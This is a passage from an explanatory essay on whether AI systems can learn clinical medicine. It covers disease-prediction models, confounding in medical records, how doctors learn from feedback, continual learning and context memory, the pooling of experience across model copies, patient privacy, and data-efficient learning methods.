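*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) provides a better test of whether such predictions hold in other populations. The researchers trained a model, Delphi-2M, on data from 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research project. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models that each cover one disease, and it can simulate a person's possible future health up to 20 years ahead. When the researchers applied it to 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its weights, it lost only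 a little accuracy.

Denmark's standard of living and health care are similar to Britain's, so a test in India would be more demanding. The researchers also warn that Delphi-2M learned biases from its data. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the average Briton and joined in middle age or later, so the training data includes nobody who died young.

Even so, these models learned how illnesses develop over many years without following patients for that long, which the fifth premise seems to rule out. A young doctor who wants to know what usually happens to people with early kidney disease has to rely on published averages, but a model like Comet can estimate the risks for a particular patient.

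### Why a good prediction doesn't settle the treatment

A doctor also has to know what would happen if the patient got a different treatment, and ordinary records are a poor guide to that. The main problem is confounding, which occurs when something that affects the choice of treatment also affects the outcome.

Suppose a drug reduces every patient's risk of death by a quarter. Doctors give it to most of their severely ill patients and to few of the mildly ill ones. The records might look like this:

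| Illness | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 of 100 (3%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Severe | 135 of 900 (15%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All patients | 138 of 1,000 (13.8%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet the people who took it died more than twice as often. A model that predicts a 13.8% risk for patients on the drug is right, because those patients are in more danger. But a system that used those predictions to choose treatments would stop prescribing a drug that saves lives.

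If the records include how ill each patient was, a careful analysis can compare similarly ill patients and find the benefit. But adding records, even a hundred million of them, only makes the wrong answer more precise if the doctor's reason was never recorded. Comet is particularly exposed to this problem because it uses no clinical notes, images or vital signs. Waxler and colleagues leave questions such as "What if metformin were initiated today?" to future work.

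Doctors' decisions can also make a model's predictions look better than they are. For most of the liver, pancreatic and joint diseases that Waxler and colleagues studied, Comet gave more than a quarter of the patients later diagnosed at least a 10% risk of the disease weeks before a doctor recorded it. But the researchers concede that Comet may only have picked up signs that a doctor already suspected the disease and had ordered tests. Epic had a similar problem with an earlier tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

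Hormone treatment after menopause is a well-known example of records misleading doctors. In the 1990s, studies that observed women without assigning them a treatment found roughly 40% less heart disease among those who took hormones. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative reported a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either a combination of two hormones or a placebo. After about five years, the women on hormones had 29% more heart disease than those on the placebo.

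The earlier data was still useful. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of those studies as if it had been a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who hadn't. Most of the contradiction disappeared. The original analysis had mainly counted women who were already taking hormones, so it missed many who were harmed soon after starting.

Shirley Wang and colleagues tested this approach on a larger scale in 2023 by using insurance records to imitate 32 randomised trials. The correlation between their estimates of the drugs' effects and the trials' results was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16.

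Past outcomes can teach a system a fair amount about treatments that doctors already use, if similar patients got different treatments and the records contain the reasons. Comparing those patients takes care, and a model that only predicts the next event doesn't do it. Records contain nothing about the effects of a new drug, so everyone still has to wait for a trial to learn them.

### What doctors learn from their own results

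The fifth premise also assumes that human doctors become good by seeing how their decisions turn out, but often they don't find out. The average patient in the earlier estimate stays in a resident's care for four days. An emergency doctor may send someone home with a diagnosis of indigestion and never hear that it was a heart attack, because the patient went to a different hospital. In 2008, Gordon Schiff, an American physician who studies diagnostic errors, described diagnosis as an open loop, a system that runs without feedback on its results.

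If doctors learned a lot from outcomes, they should keep improving throughout their careers. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of experience and quality of care. More than half of the studies found that doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure they used. In 2017, Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues compared the death rates of older Americans treated by hospital doctors of different ages. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that 10.8% died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40 and 12.1% if the doctor was 60 or over. The gap disappeared among doctors who treated large numbers of patients, so steady practice may preserve skill. These comparisons can also be confounded, but they provide no evidence that decades of watching outcomes make doctors much better.

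The difference Tsugawa found is smaller than the one in the example that needed 6,400 patients, so no doctor could have noticed it from their own patients. Researchers discover such differences by pooling results, and doctors then read about them. In residency, doctors learn mainly from supervisors, who correct a bad plan within minutes and explain what was wrong with it, which gives the resident far more than one bit of information.

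An AI system can get both kinds of teaching without waiting years, because it can read the same trials and doctors can correct its plans on the day it makes them. Because outcomes are slow, it can't quickly find out whether a new treatment is better than anything in the textbooks, but a resident can't either, and hospitals don't expect residents to. The slow feedback that matters most for ordinary competence is probably about the doctor's own habits, such as a tendency to send people home too soon. Doctors rarely get that feedback, but a hospital could give it to an AI system by linking each decision to the patient's later records.

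## Learning on the job and sharing it across copies

Telling an AI system how its patients fared helps only if the system can retain what it learns, and current models mostly can't. This is a serious problem under the sixth premise of the argument for long training, which is that part of every job is specific to one workplace and a system has to learn that part there.

### What only a workplace can teach

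A doctor who starts at a new hospital has to find out which test results come back late, whom to call at night and how each ward hands over its patients. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a similar list for companies, including how the organisation fits together, how to cooperate with the people in it and what usually goes wrong. Protocols, messages and old records contain a lot of this, and a model can read them in minutes. It still has to learn on the job what nobody has written down, what has changed since that morning and which mistakes it tends to make there.

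In 2006, Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, but operations elsewhere made no significant difference. The surgeon's own skill was the same at each hospital, so the benefit probably came from knowing the team and the equipment.

General medicine seems to depend less on local knowledge. In 2017, Daniel Blumenthal and colleagues compared permanent hospital doctors with locums, who fill in temporarily. Among older Americans, 8.8% of the locums' patients and 8.7% of the permanent doctors' patients died within 30 days, which wasn't a significant difference. But the locums' patients stayed in hospital slightly longer (5.6 days against 5.2) and cost more to treat.

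So a trained physician can apparently work in an unfamiliar hospital and keep patients about as safe as the regular staff do, though less efficiently. Even the heart surgeons didn't need a second residency. If an AI system already had a physician's general skills, the sixth premise would justify a few weeks or months to adjust. But a human newcomer improves during those months, whereas a model with fixed weights may not retain what it learned from one session to the next.

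### Patel's dilemma

Patel ran into this problem while building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. In a June post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours on these tools, and he rated the models five out of ten. A human editor might start at that level too, but would get better as Patel explained what he wanted.

In December, Patel turned the complaint into the dilemma mentioned at the start. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, teaching them skills in advance is pointless, and if they won't, general AI is not near. He thinks the labs' spending suggests that they expect models to keep learning poorly on the job.

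The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second. Learning on the job comes in degrees, and a learner usually needs some skill before a workplace can teach it much. Medical school, for example, prepares people in advance, and residency doesn't make it pointless. Patel more or less concedes this in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, by treating the prepared training as what makes an agent competent enough to start real work and learn the rest there.

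The second half of the dilemma holds only if models can't learn enough within a session to do most jobs, and several of Patel's critics think they can or soon will be able to. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that there is no good reason to want machines to learn the way humans do, just as aircraft designers long ago stopped copying birds. He expects language models to keep getting better at picking up context until the result is indistinguishable from human learning. His evidence was fairly thin, mostly that ChatGPT's memory feature had improved for him.

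Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted more of Patel's case but thought the gap was one of degree. People probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each judgement, but he thought they were improving at both. He also suspected that ordinary fine-tuning (training a finished model further on examples of one task) would have solved Patel's podcast problem.

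Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that broad training combined with learning within a session may be enough for AI systems to match the best human experts. His main example is programming, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He said users rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year.

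Patel objected that programmers are unusual because the code serves as a written memory of the job. Amodei answered that this only shows what a model can do once it has the information in front of it. Both seem right, so whether AI can learn a job much faster depends on how much of the job is recorded. Hospitals record most of a patient's history but few of the reasons a ward works the way it does.

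Amodei also sells these models, so his account of their usefulness needs independent support. Patel reminded him of a study in which experienced developers used AI on code they knew well. They felt more productive but got about 20% less done. The developers used models from early 2025, and coding models have improved a lot since then.

### Notes and long contexts

The simplest way to make a model learn at work is to have it leave notes for later sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online forum post, describes how a model could write a few short memories after each task, such as which language the company prefers, and load them in every later session. The model would also write longer documentation that later sessions look up only when needed. Coding assistants already do something like this.

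The post includes a rough calculation of how long the memories would fit. Suppose the model can hold a million tokens in its context and needs half of that for the task in hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half lasts

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the laboratory may have released a better model, which could compress the old notes. At 1,000 tokens a day instead of 10,000, the space would last 500 days. The post says its numbers are invented, but they are not obviously too optimistic, since few hospital staff memorise thousands of words of new local rules every day.

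The harder problem is writing good notes. The model has to guess what a fresh copy won't know and how the copy will react to being told. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory stored irrelevant details, and some models bring up old notes when they aren't relevant. The post suggests training this skill directly. Fresh copies would use the notes on similar and unrelated tasks, and the training program would reward the note-writer for how well the copies did, minus a penalty for the notes' length. The author had not tried this.

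Patel thinks notes can never be enough. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, he imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each one tries to play, writes advice for the next and leaves. He argues that no student will play well on the first attempt, however long the line.

That is convincing for the saxophone and probably for surgery, but less convincing for most of what a physician learns in a new hospital. A fresh copy of a medical model is like an experienced doctor filling in there, who needs to learn only what that hospital does differently.

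The other approach is to keep everything in the model's context. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel writes that employers often say a new employee isn't worth the cost for the first six months, so optimists suggest fitting those six months of experience into the context. Amodei says a million tokens can be days of human learning, and he thinks making contexts longer is an engineering problem that needs no new research.

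Patel's objection is about memory. To avoid repeating its calculations, a language model stores some numbers for every token it has read, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers, with two bytes for each number:

2 × 1,024 × 80 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB per token

Training leaves far less behind. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

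70 billion × 16 ÷ 15 trillion = 0.075 bits per token

The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much space per token as the weights. Patel calls this a difference in the amount of information stored, which is a bit misleading. A token carries at most about 16 bits, so most of the 320 KB is working results rather than new facts. But the computer still has to store them, and this difference helps explain why models use recent material so much more precisely than their training data.

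Six months of residency is about 1,920 hours of work, at 80 hours a week for 24 weeks. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, that is 3.8 million words, or about 5 million tokens. Storing those tokens in Llama's format would take 1.7 terabytes, about 12 times as much space as the model itself. Several companies already offer contexts of one or two million tokens, and newer designs store much less for each token, so holding six months of words in context is nearly feasible.

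What the resident sees over six months is harder to store. According to Patel, an hour of video takes up around a million tokens, so the resident's 1,920 hours would come to 1.9 billion tokens and about 630 terabytes. A system that has to remember how patients looked will need to throw nearly all of this away, and the difficulty is deciding what to keep.

### How well models learn within a session

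A long context is useful only if the model can learn from its contents. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues designed the first famous test of this, using Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a Kalamang grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated into Kalamang nearly as well as a person who had studied the same material, but it did clearly worse when translating from Kalamang.

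Seth Aycock and colleagues later separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. The explanations therefore contributed little to what had looked like learning a language from a textbook in minutes. This matters in medicine because a guideline may state a rule without giving an example that resembles the next patient.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, is a broader test. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that a model could not have learned in training. One gives the laws and past cases of a fictional country, and the model has to judge new cases. Others contain invented programming languages, product manuals or measurements from experiments. Each context took about 20 hours to prepare, and together they support 1,899 tasks. Without the context, models solved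 fewer than 1% of the tasks, so general knowledge alone was almost no help.

With the context, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worst, averaging 11.8%, on tasks where they had to find a rule in data or work out how a simulated environment behaved. But the marking was strict, since a task has nearly 17 criteria on average and a model must meet all of them. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would solve only about 24% of the tasks.

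Length doesn't explain these results, because the average context had only 10,400 tokens. Dou and colleagues found that models often ignored material they had been given. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) supports this. It traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements back to the material, which stated most of them explicitly. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models use a context, and they did little better than giving the models the full text.

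GPT-5.1 is from November 2025, so newer models may score much higher. A hospital's own material is also messier than a manual. A companion test, described in Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*, uses group conversations, scattered notes and records of what people did, so it is probably closer to the material on a ward.

Games provide the most encouraging evidence. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and how to win by playing. The test compares the number of actions a system needs with a human benchmark and squares the ratio, so a system that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for that level. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%.

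In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the test with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages the record of what has happened so far. For comparisons, the foundation prefers its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The other harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the context.

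Astra's weights stayed fixed in both versions, so a model can learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a person without changing them. This is strong evidence that some learning on the job doesn't require new weights. Much of the result also depended on how the software handled earlier experience, so a better memory system may help hospitals as much as a better model. But a game responds immediately to every move and makes it clear when the player has won, while work on a hospital ward lasts longer and provides neither immediate feedback nor a clear sign of success.

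### Putting lessons into the weights

When a skill can't be written down in notes, or there is too much experience to store, the model has to learn by changing its weights. The obvious way is to keep training it on each day's work, but this can damage what it learned before, because a neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained for a month on the work of one hospital's kidney ward might become worse at treating asthma.

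Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes several remedies. The simplest is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Another is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If a layer's weights form a table W with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces W with

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, the original table has 67 million weights and the addition has 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A laboratory could store a separate addition for each hospital, and could remove one that turned out badly. LoRA works well for small changes, but a table this small may not have room for a whole new specialty.

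Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting still is. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, but Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained image models forget less than small ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has an interest in making this claim because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

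Google has tried changing the network's design. Its Titans system adds a small memory network that adjusts its weights during use when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. A later approach, Nested Learning, gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. Google's test model, HOPE, did better than standard models on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn a new skill in a real setting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models are probably "just making the model forget a little bit less."

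Even if a model didn't forget, one workplace would give it little data to learn from. Cursor, a programming tool, has a model that keeps learning from its users, but it learns the same thing from all of them: which suggested edits they accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A hospital with 500 consultations a day would take about 2,200 years to reach that number.

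Patel's favourite remedy is on-policy self-distillation, which tries to move what a model has learned in context into its weights. Suppose a model has spent a week on a kidney ward, where the staff have corrected it several times for rechecking potassium levels too late. The method would work roughly like this:

1. The laboratory keeps the week's material, including the corrections, as a context c.
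2. A copy of the model without that context, called the student, gets a task x from the ward and writes an answer y.
3. A second copy, called the teacher, has the same weights but can also see c. It goes through the student's answer and, at each token, gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
4. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
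5. The program repeats this with many tasks, until the student acts without the context much as the teacher acts with it.

In symbols, the program tries to reduce

Σₜ D( p(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) )

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, y₍<t₎ is the answer before that token, and D measures how far apart the two sets are. D is zero when the sets are identical. The method is called on-policy because the student learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes.

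Nobody has to mark the answers, so the method suits work without an answer key. It also gives far more feedback than a single mark. A 500-token answer produces 500 comparisons. Most show no difference, and the potassium lesson is in the few that show one. Training the model to reproduce the whole week's transcript would be much worse, because a doctor doesn't improve by memorising everything anyone said.

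The teacher's feedback becomes less useful after the student makes a serious mistake, because the teacher would never have been in that position. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards. A more basic limit is that the student can't learn what the teacher missed. If the teacher overlooks much of its context, as models did on CL-bench, distillation won't teach the student that part.

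Patel imagines that at the end of 2027, an AI system might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or thumbs down from that person, and learn from the approved weeks. That might be good enough for office work, but a senior doctor could approve a week in which the system sent three patients home too early, because none of them had come back yet.

Forecasts about continual learning have been optimistic. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and Amodei said in February that there was a good chance of a solution within one or two years. In August, Patel was still writing about it as something to come. Start-ups are also working on it. The founders of Engram say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they want to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company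 as an employee of several years does. Their stated aim is not yet evidence that this works.

### One training run for every copy

An AI system's clearest advantage over a medical resident is that it can be copied. Suppose an AI lab spends $100 million teaching a model some part of medicine. If copies did that work across all 839,000 physicians' and surgeons' jobs in the United States, the training would cost about $119 per job. Across 1,000 jobs, it would cost $100,000 per job. If only one hospital needed the skill, its use there would have to justify the full $100 million. The same training method can therefore be well worth the money for reading chest X-rays but far too expensive for learning how one pathology laboratory stains its slides.

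Copies can also pool their experience. Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that agents might do different jobs and send what they learned to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. Once the central model has learned something, every copy can have it the same day. Human doctors also share what they learn through journals and conferences, but slowly, and each doctor has to read the article.

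Forethought's plan to record 1,000 workers for four months is a simple version of pooling. It would yield 333 years of experience (1,000 × 4 ÷ 12), slightly more than Forethought's estimate, but this would differ from 333 years of one doctor's experience. If the recording ran from May to August, it would contain hardly any winter flu. No recorded doctor would follow a patient for longer than four months, so the recordings would show thousands of people starting treatment for diabetes but wouldn't follow any of them for ten years. Recording more doctors would quickly add cases but wouldn't extend the time each patient is followed, so hospitals would have to link the recordings to older and later records.

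Seeing many different patients is still very useful for learning about rare illnesses. By the earlier estimate, a resident meets about 630 different people a year. A thousand copies with the same workload would meet 630,000. They would see about 630 cases of a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, and about six cases of one that affects one in 100,000. A single doctor would wait 160 years on average to see a case of the rarer condition.

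An AI system may not learn much from six cases, though. If it needed 1,000 examples to learn the condition, it would take 160,000 copies to collect them within a year. Low sample efficiency matters most where cases are scarce, so pooling provides enough examples of common illnesses long before it provides enough of rare ones.

When cases are common, each additional copy learns less that is new. Patel expects the first 1,000 agents in a consulting firm to learn a great deal, and the next 1,000 less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed. Suppose that 100 copies bring the error rate down to 4%, and that each tenfold increase in copies halves it. Then 1,000 copies would bring it to 2%, and 10,000 to 1%. The last 9,000 copies would remove one percentage point, which is 10,000 fewer errors among a million patients.

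A reader who replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast website thought that many jobs have a long tail of unusual cases, which determine whether a machine can replace a person or only help. Medicine seems to be one of those jobs, because illnesses combine. If unrelated conditions each affect one person in 1,000, two of them occur together in one person in a million, and three in one in a billion. No plausible number of copies will see every combination often enough to memorise it, so a medical system has to generalise from the individual conditions, as doctors do.

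Pooling also spreads mistakes. A resident's bad habit harms that resident's own patients, but a bad lesson in a shared model reaches every hospital that uses it at once. Some lessons are good in one place and harmful in another. A rural hospital with no surgeon at night may be right to transfer a patient early, but a city hospital that copied it would waste an ambulance. Somebody has to decide which lessons go into the shared weights and which stay in local notes or a local LoRA addition. Patel also asks how an AI lab would stop users from deliberately teaching the shared model something malicious.

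### Patients' privacy and employers' data

Hospitals would have to allow this learning. If 1,000 residents wore cameras for four months, the recordings would include about 208,000 patients, by the same estimate of a resident's caseload. American privacy law lets hospitals share health data fairly freely once they have removed what identifies the patient. That is manageable for a table of blood results, but in a video they would have to remove faces and voices, which are a large part of what a learner would want. Hospitals could ask patients for permission instead, but those who refuse may differ from those who agree, and a person having a stroke can't discuss it.

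Hospitals can avoid some of the problem by sharing what a model learns without sharing patient records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends only the changed weights to a central computer, which combines them. In 2021, Ittai Dayan and colleagues used this method across twenty institutions to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. By the usual measure of accuracy, the shared model was 16% better on average than models trained on data from a single institution. But weights can still leak private details. That year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got a language model to reproduce names and phone numbers from its training text.

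Companies have their own reasons to refuse to let AI train on their data. Forethought notes that AI vendors currently win business customers by promising never to do so. If a firm shares its expertise, its competitors may be able to rent an AI that has learned it a few months later. Forethought thinks payment could overcome this reluctance, because a model trained on many firms' data would be worth far more than any one firm's secrets. A more convincing suggestion is an exclusive deal, in which the AI learns from one company's data and works only for that company. Forethought accepts that learning would then be slower than with pooled data.

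Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI companies may offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and may keep their best models from those who don't. He also points out that a firm would find it hard to leave a supplier whose model had months of experience with its business, much as it is hard to replace a good employee. A hospital might reasonably worry about becoming that dependent on a supplier before it signs a contract.

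Separate models also take more computing power to run. A computer runs a large model efficiently only when it answers many requests at once, and Patel estimates that the best number for one well-known model is more than 2,400. A single user with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing power per answer. Large hospital groups could probably generate enough requests to run their own version efficiently. A village practice would have to rely on notes or a LoRA addition, which let it share the main model with other users.

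Hospitals have less commercial reason for secrecy than banks do, and doctors already publish what they learn. Epic's collection of 118 million patient records shows that hospitals can pool data at this scale when it is text and numbers. If hospitals still insisted on exclusive systems, care for common illnesses would suffer little, because a hospital with 20,000 patients a year treats enough pneumonia cases for its system to learn from. But it would see a one-in-100,000 condition only about once every five years.

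## Whether a more efficient learning method can be found

A hospital that sees a rare condition once every five years can't collect thousands of examples of it, so an AI system there would have to learn from very few cases. People who expect AI to learn medicine quickly mostly accept that today's systems can't do this well. They expect a better learning method to come along, and their argument has four steps:

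1. People learn from little data, so learning from little data is possible.
2. People also learn recent inventions such as mathematics and programming well. Evolution can't have prepared them for these, so they must have a good general way of learning as well as inherited knowledge.
3. A learning method that works in one field usually works in others, even though a network trained in one field doesn't.
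4. AI research could therefore find an efficient method on digital tasks, and the same method would learn medicine.

### People as proof that it is possible

Sutskever told Patel that people's ability to learn this way proves it can be done, which is hard to deny. But it doesn't prove that anyone will soon work out how. We know from the sun, for example, that nuclear fusion is possible, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

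On the second step, Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a lot of help with sight, hearing and movement. He thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although a five-year-old has seen fairly little of the world. But mathematics and programming were no use to our distant ancestors, so if people learn them quickly and reliably, he says, people might "just have better machine learning, period."

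People may still learn new subjects with old abilities. A child who studies algebra already has language, some sense of quantity and a talent for learning from teachers, and still needs years of lessons. Interpreting a table of blood results is a recent skill like algebra, but noticing that a child is dangerously ill or calming a frightened patient draws on abilities that evolved over millions of years. Sutskever's argument is therefore strongest for the written side of medicine, where models already do well, and weaker for work at the bedside.

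Some of what people inherit may be simple enough to copy. Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. He could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions help people judge how things are going, and that researchers could perhaps map them. Byrnes seems to doubt that inherited drives explain much of the gap in learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes more of the gap to them, because programs with an artificial form of curiosity beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. But it expects that rediscovering the more finely tuned drives will take a lot of computation, since evolution found them by trying countless animals over hundreds of millions of years.

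### Whether learning methods transfer

Forethought supports the third step with the example of AlphaZero, which mastered both chess and Go with one learning method. DeepMind developed the method for Go and then extended it to chess, but these games have far more in common with each other than with clinical work. In both, the program is given the exact rules, the full board position and a clear result at the end. AlphaZero's method depends on all three, so its success in a second board game is weak evidence that a learning method would carry over to clinical work.

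Forethought's other example, the Transformer, is better. Researchers designed this type of network, which today's language models use, to process text, but it turned out to work for images, sound and robot control too. Comet and Delphi-2M, the medical models that predict patients' future illnesses, are also Transformers.

However, the argument depends on a method that not only works in a new field but also stays efficient there. Comet learned from data on about 106 million patients. When Google researchers applied a Transformer to images in 2020, it did worse than older image networks after training on 1.3 million pictures, and did better only after training on much larger collections. The Transformer had to learn from examples that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, an assumption built into the older networks.

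There is a mathematical reason to expect this trade-off. In 1996, David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other. So a method can be efficient only if its assumptions suit the problems it is used on. Human learning shows that one set of assumptions can suit a huge range of real problems, so the theorem doesn't refute Forethought's argument. But a method developed on programming tasks might rely on an assumption that is false in medicine, such as that a mistake soon produces an error message.

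Forethought proposes testing for transfer during development. Researchers would develop a method on mathematics and programming, then try it on very different digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. They would keep only what worked across all of them and check it on a few real-world tasks. Forethought points out that evolution did not select for this kind of transfer, yet humans can learn string theory using a way of learning that evolved for hunting on the savanna.

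The plan is sensible, but the evolutionary example supports it less than it seems to. Evolution also produced the learning methods of chimpanzees and crows, which can't learn string theory. A search can produce many learners that do well in one environment but very few that generalise as people do. Hospital records would allow a more relevant test without putting patients at risk. Researchers could develop a method on the records of heart patients, then count how many kidney patients' records it needed to reach a given accuracy. If it needed far fewer than existing methods do, that would be decent evidence that the method transfers within medicine.

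### The cost of learning like a brain

Even if researchers find such a method, it may need an enormous amount of computation, though Byrnes expects it to need little. He guesses that a system with human-level ability, running at human speed, would need about one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. He bases this mainly on his view of what the brain computes, and only partly on how little data the brain needs.

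This is a bold guess. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. A good gaming card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ a second, so it would take

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 3.8 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 12,000 years

If Byrnes's system took 18 years to mature, it would use nearly 700 times less computation than Meta did and end up with broader abilities.

Memory is also a problem. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needed four bits, storing them would take 50 terabytes, about 1,600 times as much as a 32-gigabyte card holds. Byrnes's guess can be right only if most of that detail is unnecessary. He compares the brain to a transistor. Engineers describe a transistor with a 22-parameter physical model, but a computer uses it only as an on-off switch.

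Sutskever has the opposite worry, that neurons may compute more than researchers think. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues found some evidence for this. An artificial neural network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. But they didn't measure how many real neurons it would take to imitate an artificial one, and much of what the network copied may have no use in thinking. So nobody knows how much computation the brain's method needs.

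*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that greater data efficiency will mostly require more computation, and that training a human-level system would probably take more than 1,000 times what the best gaming card can provide. The known ways to learn more from each example, such as building a world model, replaying old experience or searching through imagined futures, all require extra computation. The post also argues that the brain probably doesn't have a much better rule for adjusting its connections, since the biologically realistic rules that researchers have proposed don't beat the standard method on large networks.

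The post is convincing about existing methods, but it can't rule out an unpublished one. It suggests that Byrnes may have ideas he considers too dangerous to share, and Sutskever says he has opinions about the missing principle that he can't discuss, but outsiders can't give much weight to ideas they haven't seen.

For medicine in general, the cost of computation may not matter much. A laboratory can buy more computation, though not more patients with a rare disease, and it can spread the expense over every hospital that uses the model. It couldn't spread the expense this way when teaching a model the habits of a single hospital.

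Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the same gap that general AI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes considers this compatible with his own view that something fundamental is missing. They differ mainly over what might happen next. If Byrnes is right, one discovery could lead to human-level AI on cheap hardware.

The lack of a known method is weak evidence about how long it will take to find one. Sutskever notes that the experiments behind the Transformer used at most 64 graphics processors, so a small team might find the next important idea. But many small teams have had that much computing power for years, and none has published a method that learns as efficiently as a person. Small teams are now getting more money to try. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the start-up Flapping Airplanes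 has raised $180 million to build systems that need far less data. It may abandon gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights.

### Experiments in learning from less text

Researchers have already made language models more data-efficient. The longest-running public effort to do so is the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023. Its main tracks limit training text to 10 million or 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues note in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

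The first round had more than 30 entries, and the winners outscored models trained on trillions of words. But the tests cover grammar and fairly simple language tasks, and a winning model still knows far less about the world than a child does. Many teams tried presenting easy text first, as a school would, and gained little from it. The challenge also doesn't measure how much computation a model needs to learn. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the standard tracks limit the number of passes through the text to ten but don't limit computation.

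Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens if computation were free. With the usual settings, repeating the text too often or making the network too large eventually made predictions on new text worse. The network was memorising its training data, as the pigeons did with the mammograms. The remedy was a much stronger form of weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as the network grew:

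L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a loss of about 3.47 for a network with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.43 for an infinitely large one, so extra size soon stops helping.

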